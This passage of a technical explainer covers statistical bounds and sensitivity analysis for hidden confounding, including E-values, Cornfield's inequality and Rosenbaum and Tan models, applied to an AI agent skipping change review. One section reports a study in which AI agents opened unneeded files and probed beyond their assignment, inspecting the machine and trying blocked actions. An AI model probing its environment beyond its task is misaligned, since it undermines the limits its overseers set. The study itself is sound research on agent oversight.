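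The method is meant for outcomes such as downtime, and Jung and Kang say it needs no maximum for them. It does need overlap, and it needs the same outcomes to be possible for applied and held changes. If applied changes can never cause more than two hours of downtime, the method therefore assumes that held changes couldn't have either. An engineer who held a change because it might wipe a table would dispute that. If downtime has no maximum even among applied changes, the propensity cannot cap the average, because the held changes could have caused arbitrarily long downtime if applied, and the log would be the same.

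A pretrained neural network can produce bounds much faster than older methods. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) generates many artificial causal systems, computes the true answer to a causal question in each, and trains a network to predict that answer from a sample of the system's records. Given new records, the network returns a probability distribution over possible answers, and its ends serve as the bounds. In tests with two yes-or-no variables, at least 99% of the time the bounds contained the values they should. With 400 records, they were as narrow as those from an established sampling method and took 25 milliseconds to compute instead of 1.5 seconds.

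Bellot and Dhir's guarantee applies only as the number of records grows without limit, and only to variables with finitely many values. It also assumes that the artificial systems used for training include every kind of system that could have produced the records. How often each kind appears in training can influence the shape of the distribution between the bounds. If the network gave the database a 90% probability of staying under the 5% limit, that figure would partly reflect the training mix, because nothing in the log favors one value in the range over another.

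Anyone who builds on a bound takes on its assumptions, as *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) stresses about its own method, which learns treatment rules from any valid set of bounds. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) makes the effect of those assumptions easier to see with a benchmark that compares Manski's bounds, instrument bounds and bounds that assume a limit on the strength of hidden confounding, all on the same simulated records.

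### When almost nobody tried the action

Confounding and a lack of overlap lead to the same kind of range because each leaves the action's result unknown for a known share of cases. With confounding, these are the cases where people didn't take the action. Overlap fails when people hardly ever took the action in a given situation, so there is no usable record of how it goes there.

Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, study this in ICU-Sepsis, a widely used benchmark for systems that learn to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The benchmark uses hospital records to simulate intensive care. At each step, a policy (a rule for choosing treatments) picks one of 25 treatments based on which of 713 conditions the patient is in. The patient then moves to a new condition, and this repeats until the patient survives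 or dies. A policy's score is the share of patients who survive.

The benchmark estimates a treatment's effect from the records only if doctors gave it more than 20 times to patients in that condition. This is true of 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of condition and treatment, and the rest require an assumption. The default is an averaging rule, which gives a rarely used treatment the average effect of the well-recorded treatments for the same condition. The software also has a death rule, under which a patient given a rarely used treatment dies. A policy that picks treatments at random scores 0.78 under the averaging rule, about the same as the doctors, and 0.01 under the death rule. The doctors' score drops from 0.78 to 0.42 because they sometimes gave treatments that are rare in the records.

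Alif and colleagues prove that the death rule gives a lower bound on a policy's true score, since no treatment can be worse than certain death. If patients instead survived whenever the policy chose a rare treatment, the score would rise by the probability that the policy ever chooses one. This probability corresponds to the 60% in the database example. It is 0.989 for the random policy, whose score could be from 0.008 to 0.997, and 0.476 for the doctors, whose score could be from 0.416 to 0.892.

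The averaging rule gives a lower ceiling only under the study's *no hidden benefit* assumption, which is that using a rare treatment once and then continuing with the policy is on average no better than using the well-recorded treatments that the rare one replaces. We can't test this assumption with the benchmark's data, but it is believable if doctors avoided a treatment because it harms patients, and less so if they avoided it merely because it was new or expensive.

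The study certifies one policy as better than another if the first's lower bound is above the second's upper bound. Among 50 policies trained on each of 50 simulated datasets, this settled 72.9% of comparisons with the no-hidden-benefit assumption and 53.5% without it. Most of the settled comparisons were between policies that never use rare treatments, whose scores do not depend on the invented part. Where at least one policy did use rare treatments, the method certified 46.3% of comparisons with the assumption and only 6.6% without it.

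Even the 46.3% is fragile. Alif and colleagues calculated how much hidden benefit would overturn each result, as a fraction of the maximum possible. Allowing a tenth of the maximum reduced the certified share to 24.9%. For one policy, a tenth meant rare treatments could raise survival by just 0.4 percentage points above the averaging rule's figure. That rule had ranked the policy third of 19, but the intervals did not certify it as better than any other.

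To check the certificates, the researchers ran the same procedure on simulators where they could compute every policy's true score. On a sepsis simulator, with exact data for the well-recorded treatments, all 152,237 certified comparisons were correct. The theorem guarantees this for 110,330 of them, so they mainly test the software. The other 41,907 relied on the assumption of no hidden benefit, so they are better evidence that the assumption can hold in a realistic setting. In a set of artificial problems where the researchers made rare treatments beneficial, 2,342 of the 3,459 comparisons that relied on the assumption were wrong. Most of these errors were in fragile results. Only 3% were wrong among the comparisons that would still hold with a hidden benefit more than half as large as the maximum possible.

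With estimates from a limited number of simulated patients, as in a real benchmark, 10.6% of certified comparisons on the sepsis simulator were wrong. Most of these errors involved two policies that never used rare treatments, so they came from sampling error and not from the invented part. Across seven test settings, widening the intervals by resampling the patients cut the error rate from 11% to 2.4%, but also cut the share of comparisons certified from 80% to 50%. Intervals with a strict 95% guarantee covered nearly the whole range of possible scores and certified no comparisons.

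All these intervals assume that the estimates for well-recorded treatments are free of confounding. When the researchers removed diabetes from the simulator's records but let the simulated doctors still see it, 43.7% of certified comparisons were wrong, compared with 7.5% when the records included it. The errors arose because the missing information distorted the apparent effects of common treatments, which the intervals treat as known. Rare treatments contributed almost nothing to the errors.

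## Summarising the required strength of a hidden cause in one number

Few people would believe the worst case behind the 60.8% limit, in which engineers held only changes that would have failed without review. An analyst can instead start from the claim she wants to make and calculate how strong a hidden cause would need to be to overturn it. Epidemiologists made an early calculation of this kind in the 1950s, during the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer.

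### Cornfield's inequality

Studies had found that smokers developed lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some people might carry genes that both inclined them to smoke and gave them cancer. *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) recounts that Fisher supported this with data on twins. Smoking habits clearly differed in 51% of fraternal pairs but only 24% of identical pairs.

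Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), calculated what such a gene would have to do. Suppose smoking is harmless. A share $s$ of smokers and a smaller share $n$ of non-smokers carry the gene. Carriers have a cancer risk of $a$, and everyone else has a lower risk $b$. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{smoker})}{P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{non-smoker})} = \frac{a s + b(1-s)}{a n + b(1-n)} \le \frac{s}{n}.$$

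If only carriers get cancer, $b$ is 0 and the ratio is exactly $s/n$. Any risk among non-carriers brings the ratio closer to 1. To explain a ninefold risk, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 5% of non-smokers carried it, at least 45% of smokers would have to. If more than one in nine non-smokers carried it, the gene could not explain the whole association.

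James Schlesselman proved a companion inequality in 1978, as Leppälä (2023) notes in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*. It implies that the gene must also multiply a person's cancer risk at least ninefold.

These inequalities rule out any weaker hidden cause as the full explanation, but not a strong enough one. Cornfield and colleagues argued that nobody had found or suggested a strong enough candidate. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, points out that they could not refute every counterargument and also relied on animal experiments and consistent results across many kinds of study. Heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, which made a genetic explanation even harder to defend.

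Cornfield's inequality compares how common the gene is among smokers and non-smokers. Schield notes that Fisher instead compared smoking habits between genetic groups. The factor of about two between Fisher's twin figures therefore can't be compared directly with nine. The same mistake is easy to make with the database. In the triage world, hard changes are 80% of the held changes and 20% of the applied ones, and this ratio of 4 is the one that belongs in the inequality. Engineers held 86% of hard changes and 27% of easy ones, but that ratio of about 3 is the kind Fisher used.

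### From two inequalities to the E-value

Each of the two inequalities allows the other association to be infinitely strong. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combine the two associations in one formula. For the database, let $\delta$ be the largest factor by which any hidden kind of change is more common among held changes than among applied ones. Let $\gamma$ be the largest ratio between the outage risks of two hidden kinds of change that engineers treat the same way. The hidden cause can alter the observed risk ratio by at most the *bounding factor*

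$$B = \frac{\delta\gamma}{\delta+\gamma-1}.$$

With just two kinds of change, risky and ordinary, the formula takes a few lines to derive. Suppose risky changes fail $\gamma$ times as often as ordinary ones when applied at once, and that they make up a share $h$ of held changes and $h/\delta$ of applied ones. Without review, held changes would then fail more often than applied ones by a factor of

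$$\frac{1+(\gamma-1)h}{1+(\gamma-1)h/\delta}.$$

This factor grows with $h$ and equals $B$ when every held change is risky ($h=1$). Ding and VanderWeele prove that the same limit holds for any number of hidden factors, of any type and in any combination.

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduce the two strengths to one by setting them equal. If an association has a risk ratio of $R$, a hidden cause can explain all of it only if $B$ is at least $R$. Putting $\delta=\gamma=E$ gives $E^2/(2E-1)=R$, and so

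$$E = R+\sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

This is the *E-value*. For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse.

One of the smoking studies found a risk ratio of 10.73. By the older inequalities, a gene would need a risk ratio of at least 10.73 with both smoking and cancer to explain this association. But Ding and VanderWeele show that a gene with those strengths would still leave smokers with at least 1.91 times the risk of nonsmokers. If the gene's two ratios were equal, each would have to be at least 20.95 to explain the association fully, and this number is the E-value.

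In the database, 2% of applied changes and 4% of held changes caused outages. The risk ratio is 0.5, its inverse is 2, and the E-value is $2+\sqrt{2}$, or about 3.41. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.39 to 0.64. VanderWeele and Ding recommend also reporting an E-value for the limit nearer to 1. Here that limit is 0.64, and its E-value is about 2.5. A hidden cause of that strength could leave the data statistically compatible with no benefit from skipping review.

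The E-value of 3.41 corresponds to an extreme case in which every held change is risky, along with 29% of the applied ones. Without review, risky changes would fail 4% of the time and ordinary ones 1.2%. If only half of the held changes were risky and both ratios stayed at 3.41, held changes would fail 3.3% of the time without review, and skipping review would still look better. VanderWeele and Ding acknowledge that a hidden cause as strong as the E-value could explain the association but need not.

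### E-values for the company's own claims

A standard E-value addresses whether an action has any effect, which may not be the safety claim. Claim B, that the agent does no worse than the engineers, allows up to 4% failures among held changes. That is twice the rate among applied changes, so the required bounding factor is 2 and the E-value happens to equal the standard one, 3.41.

For claim A, the corresponding limit is 7%, which is 3.5 times the failure rate among applied changes. The E-value is therefore $3.5+\sqrt{3.5\times2.5}$, or about 6.5. If the true failure rate for applied changes is 2.4%, the top of its confidence interval, the E-value drops to about 5.

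Even 6.5 is less reassuring than it looks. In the triage world, claim A is false even though hard changes are only 4 times as common among held changes. Easy changes never fail there, so $\gamma$ is infinite, $B$ equals $\delta$, and 8% of held changes would fail without review. With $\delta$ at 4, a $\gamma$ of 21 would be enough to bring the action risk to 5%. A ratio of 21 is quite possible, because engineers may well recognise some changes that carry almost no risk.

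It is also a mistake to assume that a hidden cause can explain an association whenever one of its ratios exceeds the E-value. For an observed risk ratio of 3, the E-value is 5.45. Ding and VanderWeele consider a hidden cause with ratios of 5.5 and 3.1. The first exceeds the E-value and the second exceeds Cornfield's minimum, but the bounding factor is only 2.24, so this cause could not explain the association. They recommend a table of results for many pairs of strengths and say a study should report at least the E-value.

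### Curious AI agents

In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) followed 200 AI agents the way epidemiologists follow groups of people. The agents ran on nine language models, and each worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks in a simulated computer environment. The researchers told the agents which files each task needed and that the task did not involve the other files in the folder, but did not forbid opening the other files. They recorded "curiosity" when an agent opened an unneeded file in its task folder, and "probing" when it went beyond its assignment, for instance by listing files outside the folder, inspecting the machine or trying something the environment blocked.

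Curiosity occurred in 23% of the 3,600 tasks and probing in 18%. After adjusting for the language model, the task and how far into the task the agent was, the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high for agents that had been curious earlier in a task as for agents that had never been curious (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). If the link is causal, preventing curiosity would prevent about a quarter of probing, and restricting which files an agent can open is perhaps one way to do that. Curiosity became less common as the agents completed more tasks, but probing did not.

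Jiang and Colditz warn that unmeasured confounding remains possible but do not calculate an E-value, so the ones below are not theirs. Probing was common enough that its odds ratio of 1.96 overstates the risk ratio. Taking the square root, a standard approximation, gives a risk ratio of 1.40 and an E-value of about 2.15. The same calculation for the odds ratio's lower limit of 1.08 gives an E-value of about 1.24.

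A hidden cause of that strength is plausible. An agent that is stuck because it cannot get its code to work may look through the spare files in its folder and then search the rest of the machine. Knowing the model, the task and the number of commands would not fully reveal which agents were stuck. If being stuck had a risk ratio of 1.24 with both behaviours, it could bring the lower limit down to no effect. A developer therefore has little reason yet to expect that hiding the spare files would reduce probing.

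The finding from a second cohort of 106 agents is even more vulnerable to hidden confounding. Agents that had checked their data more often in earlier tasks were less likely to give a wrong or missing answer in the next, with an odds ratio of 0.82 per standard deviation of checking (interval 0.67 to 0.98). The same approximation gives E-values of about 1.44 for the estimate and 1.11 for the upper limit of the interval.

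The choice of scale makes a large difference. An analyst who forgot the square root would get an E-value of 3.33 for curiosity instead of 2.15. Leppälä avoids the conversion by bounding odds ratios directly. Under those bounds, a yes-or-no hidden factor would need an odds ratio of about 5.7 with both curiosity and probing. This figure isn't directly comparable with 2.15, because odds ratios are further from 1 than risk ratios for the same association, and the gap is large when the behaviour or the factor is common.

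### The robustness value

Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that Cornfield-type calculations work best for yes-or-no outcomes and risk ratios. Analysts who study an outcome such as minutes of downtime often use linear regression instead. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett introduced the *robustness value* for those estimates in 2020. If a hidden confounder explains equal shares of the variation in the action and in the outcome, the robustness value is the smallest such share that could reduce the estimate to zero. Both shares refer to the variation left over after the regression has accounted for the recorded variables.

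The analyst needs only the estimate's $t$-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of records minus the number of fitted coefficients. With $f=|t|/\sqrt{\text{degrees of freedom}}$,

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right).$$

A regression of outages on whether engineers applied the change at once has a $t$-statistic of about 5.6 with nearly 10,000 degrees of freedom, which gives a robustness value of about 5.4%. This looks fragile, while an E-value of 3.41 for the same log looks fairly strong. The difference comes mostly from the scale. Outages are rare and largely a matter of chance, so even an important cause explains little of the variation in them. In the triage world, whether a change is hard explains only about 2.5% of the remaining variation in outages, but it also explains 35% of the variation in which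 changes engineers held, and the two together are enough to reverse the result.

The robustness value lets an analyst compare a hidden confounder with recorded variables, because she can calculate how much of the variation each recorded variable explains. Its main limitation is that it assumes a linear model. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) describes an extension by Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues that does not assume a linear form for the outcome. It also describes a simpler measure, the *G-value*, which is the distance from the confidence interval to no effect. In the database, skipping review appears to lower the outage rate by 2 percentage points, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.7, so the G-value is 1.3 points.

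### Objections to the E-value

The E-value depends only on the risk ratio. For ratios above 2, it is almost exactly 0.5 less than twice the ratio. In *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values for Sensitivity Analyses of Observational Studies* (2019), Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that it adds no information to the effect estimate. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland has objected that it also ignores what people know about likely confounders, including how common they are and how closely they correlate with the recorded variables.

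VanderWeele and Ding meant the E-value to be read alongside the variables a study has adjusted for. They describe two imaginary studies of breastfeeding that both have an E-value of 2.5. One adjusted for education, income, occupation and wealth, and the other only for whether the mother went to college. The first is more robust, because a hidden cause would need that strength beyond what all four variables already explain. This is a fair reply, but it means a reader cannot judge the 2.5 without knowing the study. Similarly, a 3.41 would be stronger evidence if it came from a log that records each change's size, author and target table than from one that records only the date.

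They also show that the E-value and the p-value can rank evidence differently. The association between breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia has a risk ratio of 0.80, a p-value below 0.001 and an E-value of 1.8. The association between breastfeeding and ovarian cancer in mothers has a larger p-value, 0.006, but also a larger E-value, 3.4. The leukaemia association is less likely to be a chance result, but a weaker hidden cause could explain it. Ioannidis and colleagues could answer that the two risk ratios already show this. The E-value mainly helps readers who would otherwise look only at the p-value.

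No threshold separates a good E-value from a bad one, and researchers tend to read theirs favourably. In *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) searched for every paper up to the end of 2018 that cited one of the two founding papers and gave E-values for its own data. They found 87 papers with 516 E-values. Few concluded that confounding threatened their results, and Blum and colleagues report that the E-values in those few overlapped with those in the rest. A small E-value doesn't prove confounding, even though it is easier to think of confounders for a small risk ratio. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, in a 2009 commentary that Schield reproduces, criticised the habit of dismissing every relative risk below 3.

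The E-value can also mislead readers about how likely sufficient hidden confounding is. Ioannidis and colleagues worry about many weak confounders acting together. In the database, five unrelated hidden factors could together explain the whole association even if each had a ratio of only 1.6 with both holding and outages. The formula covers this case, since $\delta$ and $\gamma$ can describe a set of factors, but someone who reads "3.41" will probably look for one strong cause and feel reassured when they can't think of one.

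In other cases the formula is too pessimistic. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) sets out the statistician Arvid Sjölander's limits on the true risk ratio, which depend only on the data. Suppose engineers had applied half of all changes immediately and reviewed the other half first, and outages had followed 30% of the immediate changes and 60% of the reviewed ones. The true risk ratio could then be at most 2.2, whatever the hidden cause. With both strengths set to 10, the bounding factor would allow a risk ratio of 2.6, which is impossible given these data.

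Confounding is also only one source of error. If engineers watch reviewed changes more closely, they may trace more outages to those changes, making unreviewed changes look safer than they are. The E-value for a log with this error would still be 3.41. VanderWeele and Ding list measurement error, selection bias and missing data as separate problems.

VanderWeele, Mathur and Ding (2019) replied to the critics in *Correcting Misinterpretations of the E-Value*. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) accepted that the literature survey had documented real misuse, and they called for reporting guidelines. Both sides agree that someone has to consider which hidden causes are likely in each case, but they disagree about whether reporting a standard number makes researchers more likely to do this or to skip it.

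### Language models as analysts

Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, tested whether language models could do both the arithmetic and the judging. They gave ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro summaries of four published medical studies containing 11 effect estimates in total. The prompts left out the E-value formula. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini matched all 11 published E-values, including four for ratios below 1, which the analyst has to invert first. DeepSeek's answers were off by up to 0.23.

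The models also rated how likely hidden confounding was to explain each association, choosing from "unlikely", "possibly" and "highly likely". DeepSeek chose "possibly" every time, for E-values from 1.32 to 4.25. The other three agreed with one another in 8 of the 11 cases. For an E-value of 1.32, Claude chose "highly likely" while ChatGPT and Gemini chose "possibly".

The verdicts of those three models followed the size of the E-value, which Xiang and colleagues count as a success. But a model could achieve that by applying cut-offs to the number, which the critics warn against, and there was no independent evidence of how much confounding each study had. The models' suggestions for hidden confounders may be more useful. For smoking and lung scarring, all four models suggested exposure to dust or other hazards at work, which the original study had not measured. In the database example, a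 model could suggest engineers' knowledge of which tables are no longer in use as a confounder, and the company could then start recording it.

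## Computing worst-case risk for a stated strength of confounding

The E-value measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a claim. An analyst can also state how strongly hidden reasons could have swayed the engineers, then compute the highest action risk consistent with both the log and that assumption. For the database, this risk lies between the logged 2%, which is correct if hidden reasons played no part, and Manski's bound of 60.8%, which assumes no limit on their influence.

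### Two ways to state the strength

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum introduced the older of the two standard models in 1987, for studies that match similar cases. Under this model, if two database changes look the same in the log, the odds that engineers apply one immediately are at most Γ times the odds for the other. If the engineers applied exactly one of them immediately, the two changes were equally likely to be the one applied when Γ is 1. When Γ is 2, the chance that it was the first lies between one third and two thirds.

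Analysts mostly use this model to test the hypothesis that the action has no effect on any case. They compute the largest p-value that a confounder within the limit could produce, and raise Γ until the test no longer rejects the hypothesis. *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* calls the Γ at that point the *sensitivity value*.

Zhiqiang Tan's *marginal sensitivity model*, from 2006, compares each change with the average for its recorded type instead of with another change. If $x$ is what the log records and $u$ is everything else the engineers knew, then

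$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \ \le\ \frac{P(\text{applied}\mid x,u)\,/\,P(\text{held}\mid x,u)}{P(\text{applied}\mid x)\,/\,P(\text{held}\mid x)}\ \le\ \Lambda.$$

The denominator, taken from the log, is 4,000 to 6,000, or two thirds. With Λ at 2, the odds for any hidden kind of change lie between one third and four thirds, so engineers would apply it between 25% and 57% of the time. The model does not limit how many hidden factors there are or how strongly they affect outages.

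Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, prove that if the marginal model holds with some Λ, Rosenbaum's model holds with Γ = Λ². They also prove that if Rosenbaum's model holds with some Γ, the marginal model holds with Λ = Γ. In the triage world, engineers applied easy changes at odds of 8 to 3, four times the average odds, and hard changes at odds of 1 to 6, a quarter of the average. A Λ of 4 therefore covers both kinds, but comparing easy changes with hard ones gives a Γ of 16. A value chosen for one of these numbers should therefore not be used in a formula meant for the other.

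### The worst case for a yes-or-no harm

By Bayes' theorem, the limit on the engineers' choices also limits how much the held changes can differ from the applied ones. If the odds of applying some kind of change are a third of the average odds, that kind is three times as common among held changes as among applied ones. Under the marginal model, no kind can be more than Λ times as common among held changes as among applied ones. Changes that would cause an outage if applied at once make up 2% of the applied changes, so they make up at most Λ × 2% of the held ones.

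The same argument applies to changes that would go well, which must be at least 1/Λ times as common among held changes as among applied ones. Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, combine the two limits. If $\mu$ is the outage rate among applied changes and $q$ the rate at which held changes would have failed without review, then

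$$q \ \le\ \min\left\{\Lambda\mu,\ \ 1-\frac{1-\mu}{\Lambda}\right\}.$$

The first term is the smaller one as long as $\mu$ is below $1/(1+\Lambda)$. For a 2% outage rate, that covers every Λ up to 49. The bound on the action risk is then

$$0.4 \times 2\% + 0.6 \times \Lambda \times 2\% \ =\ 2\% \times (0.4 + 0.6\,\Lambda).$$

| Λ | Highest failure rate among held changes | Range for the action risk | Share of would-be outages that engineers applied, in the worst case |
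|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 40% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.4% to 3.2% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 1.2% to 4.4% | 18% |
| 3.5 | 7% | 1.1% to 5% | 16% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.0% to 6.8% | 12% |
| No limit | 100% | 0.8% to 60.8% | 1.3% |

Claim A, that the action risk is below 5%, has a breakdown value of 3.5. At that strength, 500 of the 10,000 changes would fail if applied at once, and engineers applied only 80 of them. Engineers would have to spot trouble well enough to apply only 16% of the dangerous changes while applying 40% of all changes. Claim B, that the agent does no worse than the engineers, is no longer guaranteed once Λ exceeds 2. Claim C has no breakdown value, because the log is not enough to guarantee it even without hidden confounding.

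The bound is sharp, since a smaller value would be too low for the triage world. Λ is 4 there, so the formula gives 2% × 2.8 = 5.6%, which is exactly the outage rate the agent would cause.

These figures treat the logged 2% as exact. The one-sided 95% upper limit for that rate is about 2.36%, which lowers claim A's breakdown value to about 2.9. For claim B, both outage rates in the log are uncertain, and allowing for this at the same 95% level lowers the breakdown value from 2 to about 1.6.

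Once Λ exceeds 49, the second term in the formula determines the highest possible failure rate among held changes. As Λ grows further, that rate rises slowly from 98% towards 100%, and the bound on the action risk approaches Manski's 60.8%.

Any finite Λ rests on the strong assumption that engineers applied at least some changes of every hidden kind. If the 4,000 applied changes had caused no outages, the formula would give a worst case of 0% for every finite Λ, ignoring sampling error. But the log would look the same if engineers had recognised every dangerous change and held it. If the company suspects that its engineers never applied a certain kind of change, no finite Λ is large enough.

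### Why these figures differ from the E-value

Claim B has an E-value of 3.41 and a breakdown value of 2 on the Λ scale. For claim A, the values are about 6.5 and 3.5. The E-value and the breakdown value are calculated from the same log with the same arithmetic, but they rest on different assumptions about the hidden cause's effect on outages.

The marginal model limits only $\delta$, which measures how unevenly a hidden kind of change is spread between held and applied changes. It puts no limit on $\gamma$, the strength of the effect on outages, so a cause needs a $\delta$ of only 2 to double the failure rate. The E-value sets the two strengths equal, which limits the cause's effect on outages, so the cause has to be more unevenly spread to double the failure rate. Rosenbaum describes the same property of Γ in *Package {fugue}*, the manual for his software, where Γ corresponds to a confounder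 with strength Γ on one side and unlimited strength on the other.

At a Λ of 3, the agent could cause 440 outages, compared with the engineers' 320. Anyone who read 3.41 as a value of Λ would wrongly conclude that claim B is safe at that strength.

Λ is the safer choice if the company's engineers may recognise some changes as practically riskless, because the company then has no basis for limiting $\gamma$. If the company has good reason to think that no hidden kind is more than, say, five times as risky as another, the two-strength formula gives a tighter bound because it includes that limit.

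### Outcomes measured in minutes

For an outcome such as downtime, the worst case depends on the whole distribution in the log, not just a rate. As in the calculation for claim D, each applied record stands for between 1.75 and 4 changes when Λ is 2. The worst case gives the heavy weight to the records with the most downtime, so computing it requires finding the level of downtime at which the heavy weights stop.

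Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, show that the log determines how many records get the heavy weight. The records must stand for 2.5 changes each on average, which holds if a third of them stand for 4 and the rest for 1.75. In general, the heavy weight goes to records above the $\Lambda/(\Lambda+1)$ quantile, which is the top third when Λ is 2 and the top quarter when Λ is 3.

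Suppose the applied changes of some type cause 6 minutes of downtime on average, made up of 12 minutes for the worst third and 3 minutes for the rest. Dorn and colleagues write the worst-case average for the held changes as a mixture:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\times(\text{ordinary average}) \ +\ \left(1-\frac{1}{\Lambda}\right)\times(\text{average of the worst } \tfrac{1}{1+\Lambda}).$$

With Λ at 2, this is half of 6 plus half of 12, or 9 minutes. Averaging this with the 40% of changes that engineers applied gives a bound of 7.8 minutes for all changes. A larger Λ gives the tail more weight and narrows it to more extreme outcomes. The yes-or-no formula is a special case. Outages are 2% of the applied records, so they all fall within the worst third and each gets the full weight.

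Earlier bounds for the marginal model were too wide because they did not require the weights to have the right average. Zhao and colleagues let every weight take any value in its range and then divided by the total. In the database with Λ at 2, their method would give the 80 outages a weight of 4 and the other 3,920 records a weight of 1.75. The records would then represent 7,180 changes instead of the actual 10,000, and the bound would be 320 out of 7,180, or 4.5%, instead of 3.2%. This bound is valid but loose, so claim A would appear to break down at a Λ of about 2.2 instead of 3.5.

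When the log records several types of change, the weights must average correctly within each type. Dorn and Guo illustrate this with an invented study in which a coin toss decides the treatment and a recorded variable strongly predicts the outcome. The older method allows for the possibility that people with high values of that variable had a two-thirds chance of treatment, even though they were treated half the time in the data. At a Λ of 2, the true range for the average treated outcome is −0.27 to 0.27. If the recorded variable has a standard deviation of 3, the older method gives a range more than three times as wide.

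Tan noticed these constraints in 2006 but thought them intractable, because the weights have to reproduce the average of every function of the recorded variables. Dorn and Guo prove that each end of the range needs only one function, the quantile cut-off predicted from the recorded variables.

They also show that hidden confounding can bias the estimate less when recorded variables predict the outcome well. A more detailed log could therefore narrow the range for downtime at a given Λ, but not Manski's overall range. It would do little for rare outages, because the yes-or-no bound stays proportional to the average outage rate until some recorded type fails more often than $1/(1+\Lambda)$, which is a quarter of the time when Λ is 3.

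### Estimating the bound from a real log

The company can compute its bound by counting only because its 10,000 changes are alike in everything recorded. In most logs, few cases are exactly alike, so the analyst has to fit models. For a yes-or-no harm such as an outage, she needs models of the propensity and the outage rate. For downtime, she also needs models of the quantile cut-off and the worst-case average.

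The estimator that Dorn and colleagues propose is *doubly robust*, meaning that it can remain accurate when one of its two models is wrong. The analyst fits the models on some parts of the log and applies them to the others. She uses the actual outcome for each applied change and the worst-case prediction for each held change. Then she uses the applied changes to correct the predictions. If the applied changes failed more often than the outage model predicted, she adds the excess, multiplied by Λ and by the estimated odds of holding such a change.

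If engineers applied 100 of 1,000 table rewrites, and 10 of those 100 were followed by outages, the propensity and the outage rate are both 10%, and the correct bound at a Λ of 2 is 19%. The propensity model might wrongly estimate 40%, and the outage model might wrongly estimate 2%.

| Propensity model | Outage model | Outages from actual results and predictions | Correction | Estimated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
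| 10% (right) | 10% (right) | 190 | 0 | 19% |
| 40% (wrong) | 10% (right) | 190 | 0 | 19% |
| 10% (right) | 2% (wrong) | 46 | 144 | 19% |
| 40% (wrong) | 2% (wrong) | 46 | 24 | 7% |

In the second row, the outage model leaves no excess, so the wrong propensity multiplies zero. In the third row, the correction cancels the entire prediction error. When both models are wrong, the estimate is far too low, and the error is not visible in the output. Both models are most likely to fail on the types of change that engineers rarely applied.

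An error in the quantile cut-off does less harm. The correct cut-off gives the lowest upper bound, so any other makes the bound too high. Dorn and colleagues prove that, in large samples, a poor cut-off makes the estimated range too wide rather than too narrow, provided that either the propensity model or the model of the worst-case average is sound. They call this property *double validity*.

Intervals can still miss the true range too often when the sample is small. In one of Dorn and Guo's simulations with 500 records, 90% intervals contained the true range only about 85% of the time, even though the quantile model had the right form. Zhao and colleagues found that their intervals also had lower coverage than intended when some propensities were close to zero, and that the shortfall grew with Λ. A record with a propensity of 1% represents 100 cases if there is no hidden confounding, and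 up to 298 if Λ is 3, so one unusual outcome can shift the bound substantially.

Dorn and colleagues applied their estimator to records of 5,735 critically ill adults at five US hospital centres. Some had received a right heart catheter, a tube that doctors pass into the heart to take measurements. If there was no hidden confounding, the procedure lowered 30-day survival by 5.4 percentage points. The sharp range of possible effects includes zero once Λ reaches 1.23, compared with 1.17 for the older method. Once sampling error is included, the evidence of harm holds only up to a Λ of 1.12, which is enough to raise a patient's 40% chance of getting the catheter to 43%. The finding could therefore be explained by a very slight tendency to choose patients who were sicker in ways the records don't show.

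Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2026), in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, estimate the sharp bound differently, by having a solver find the record weights that make the proposed policy look worst. Each weight must stay within the limits set by Λ, and the weights must average to the correct value in every recorded situation. Few records share a situation, so they estimate each average from similar records, using a *kernel*, a formula for how similar two situations are. The problem is *convex*, which means the solver cannot get stuck on weights that are worst only among nearby alternatives.

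This framework includes Dorn and Guo's method as a special case. It also handles limits other than Λ and actions that are quantities, such as the speed of a change. A poorly chosen kernel can miss some constraints, which makes the bound too cautious. A more important limitation is that Ishikawa and colleagues assume the analyst knows the propensity exactly, so their guarantees do not cover errors in estimating it.

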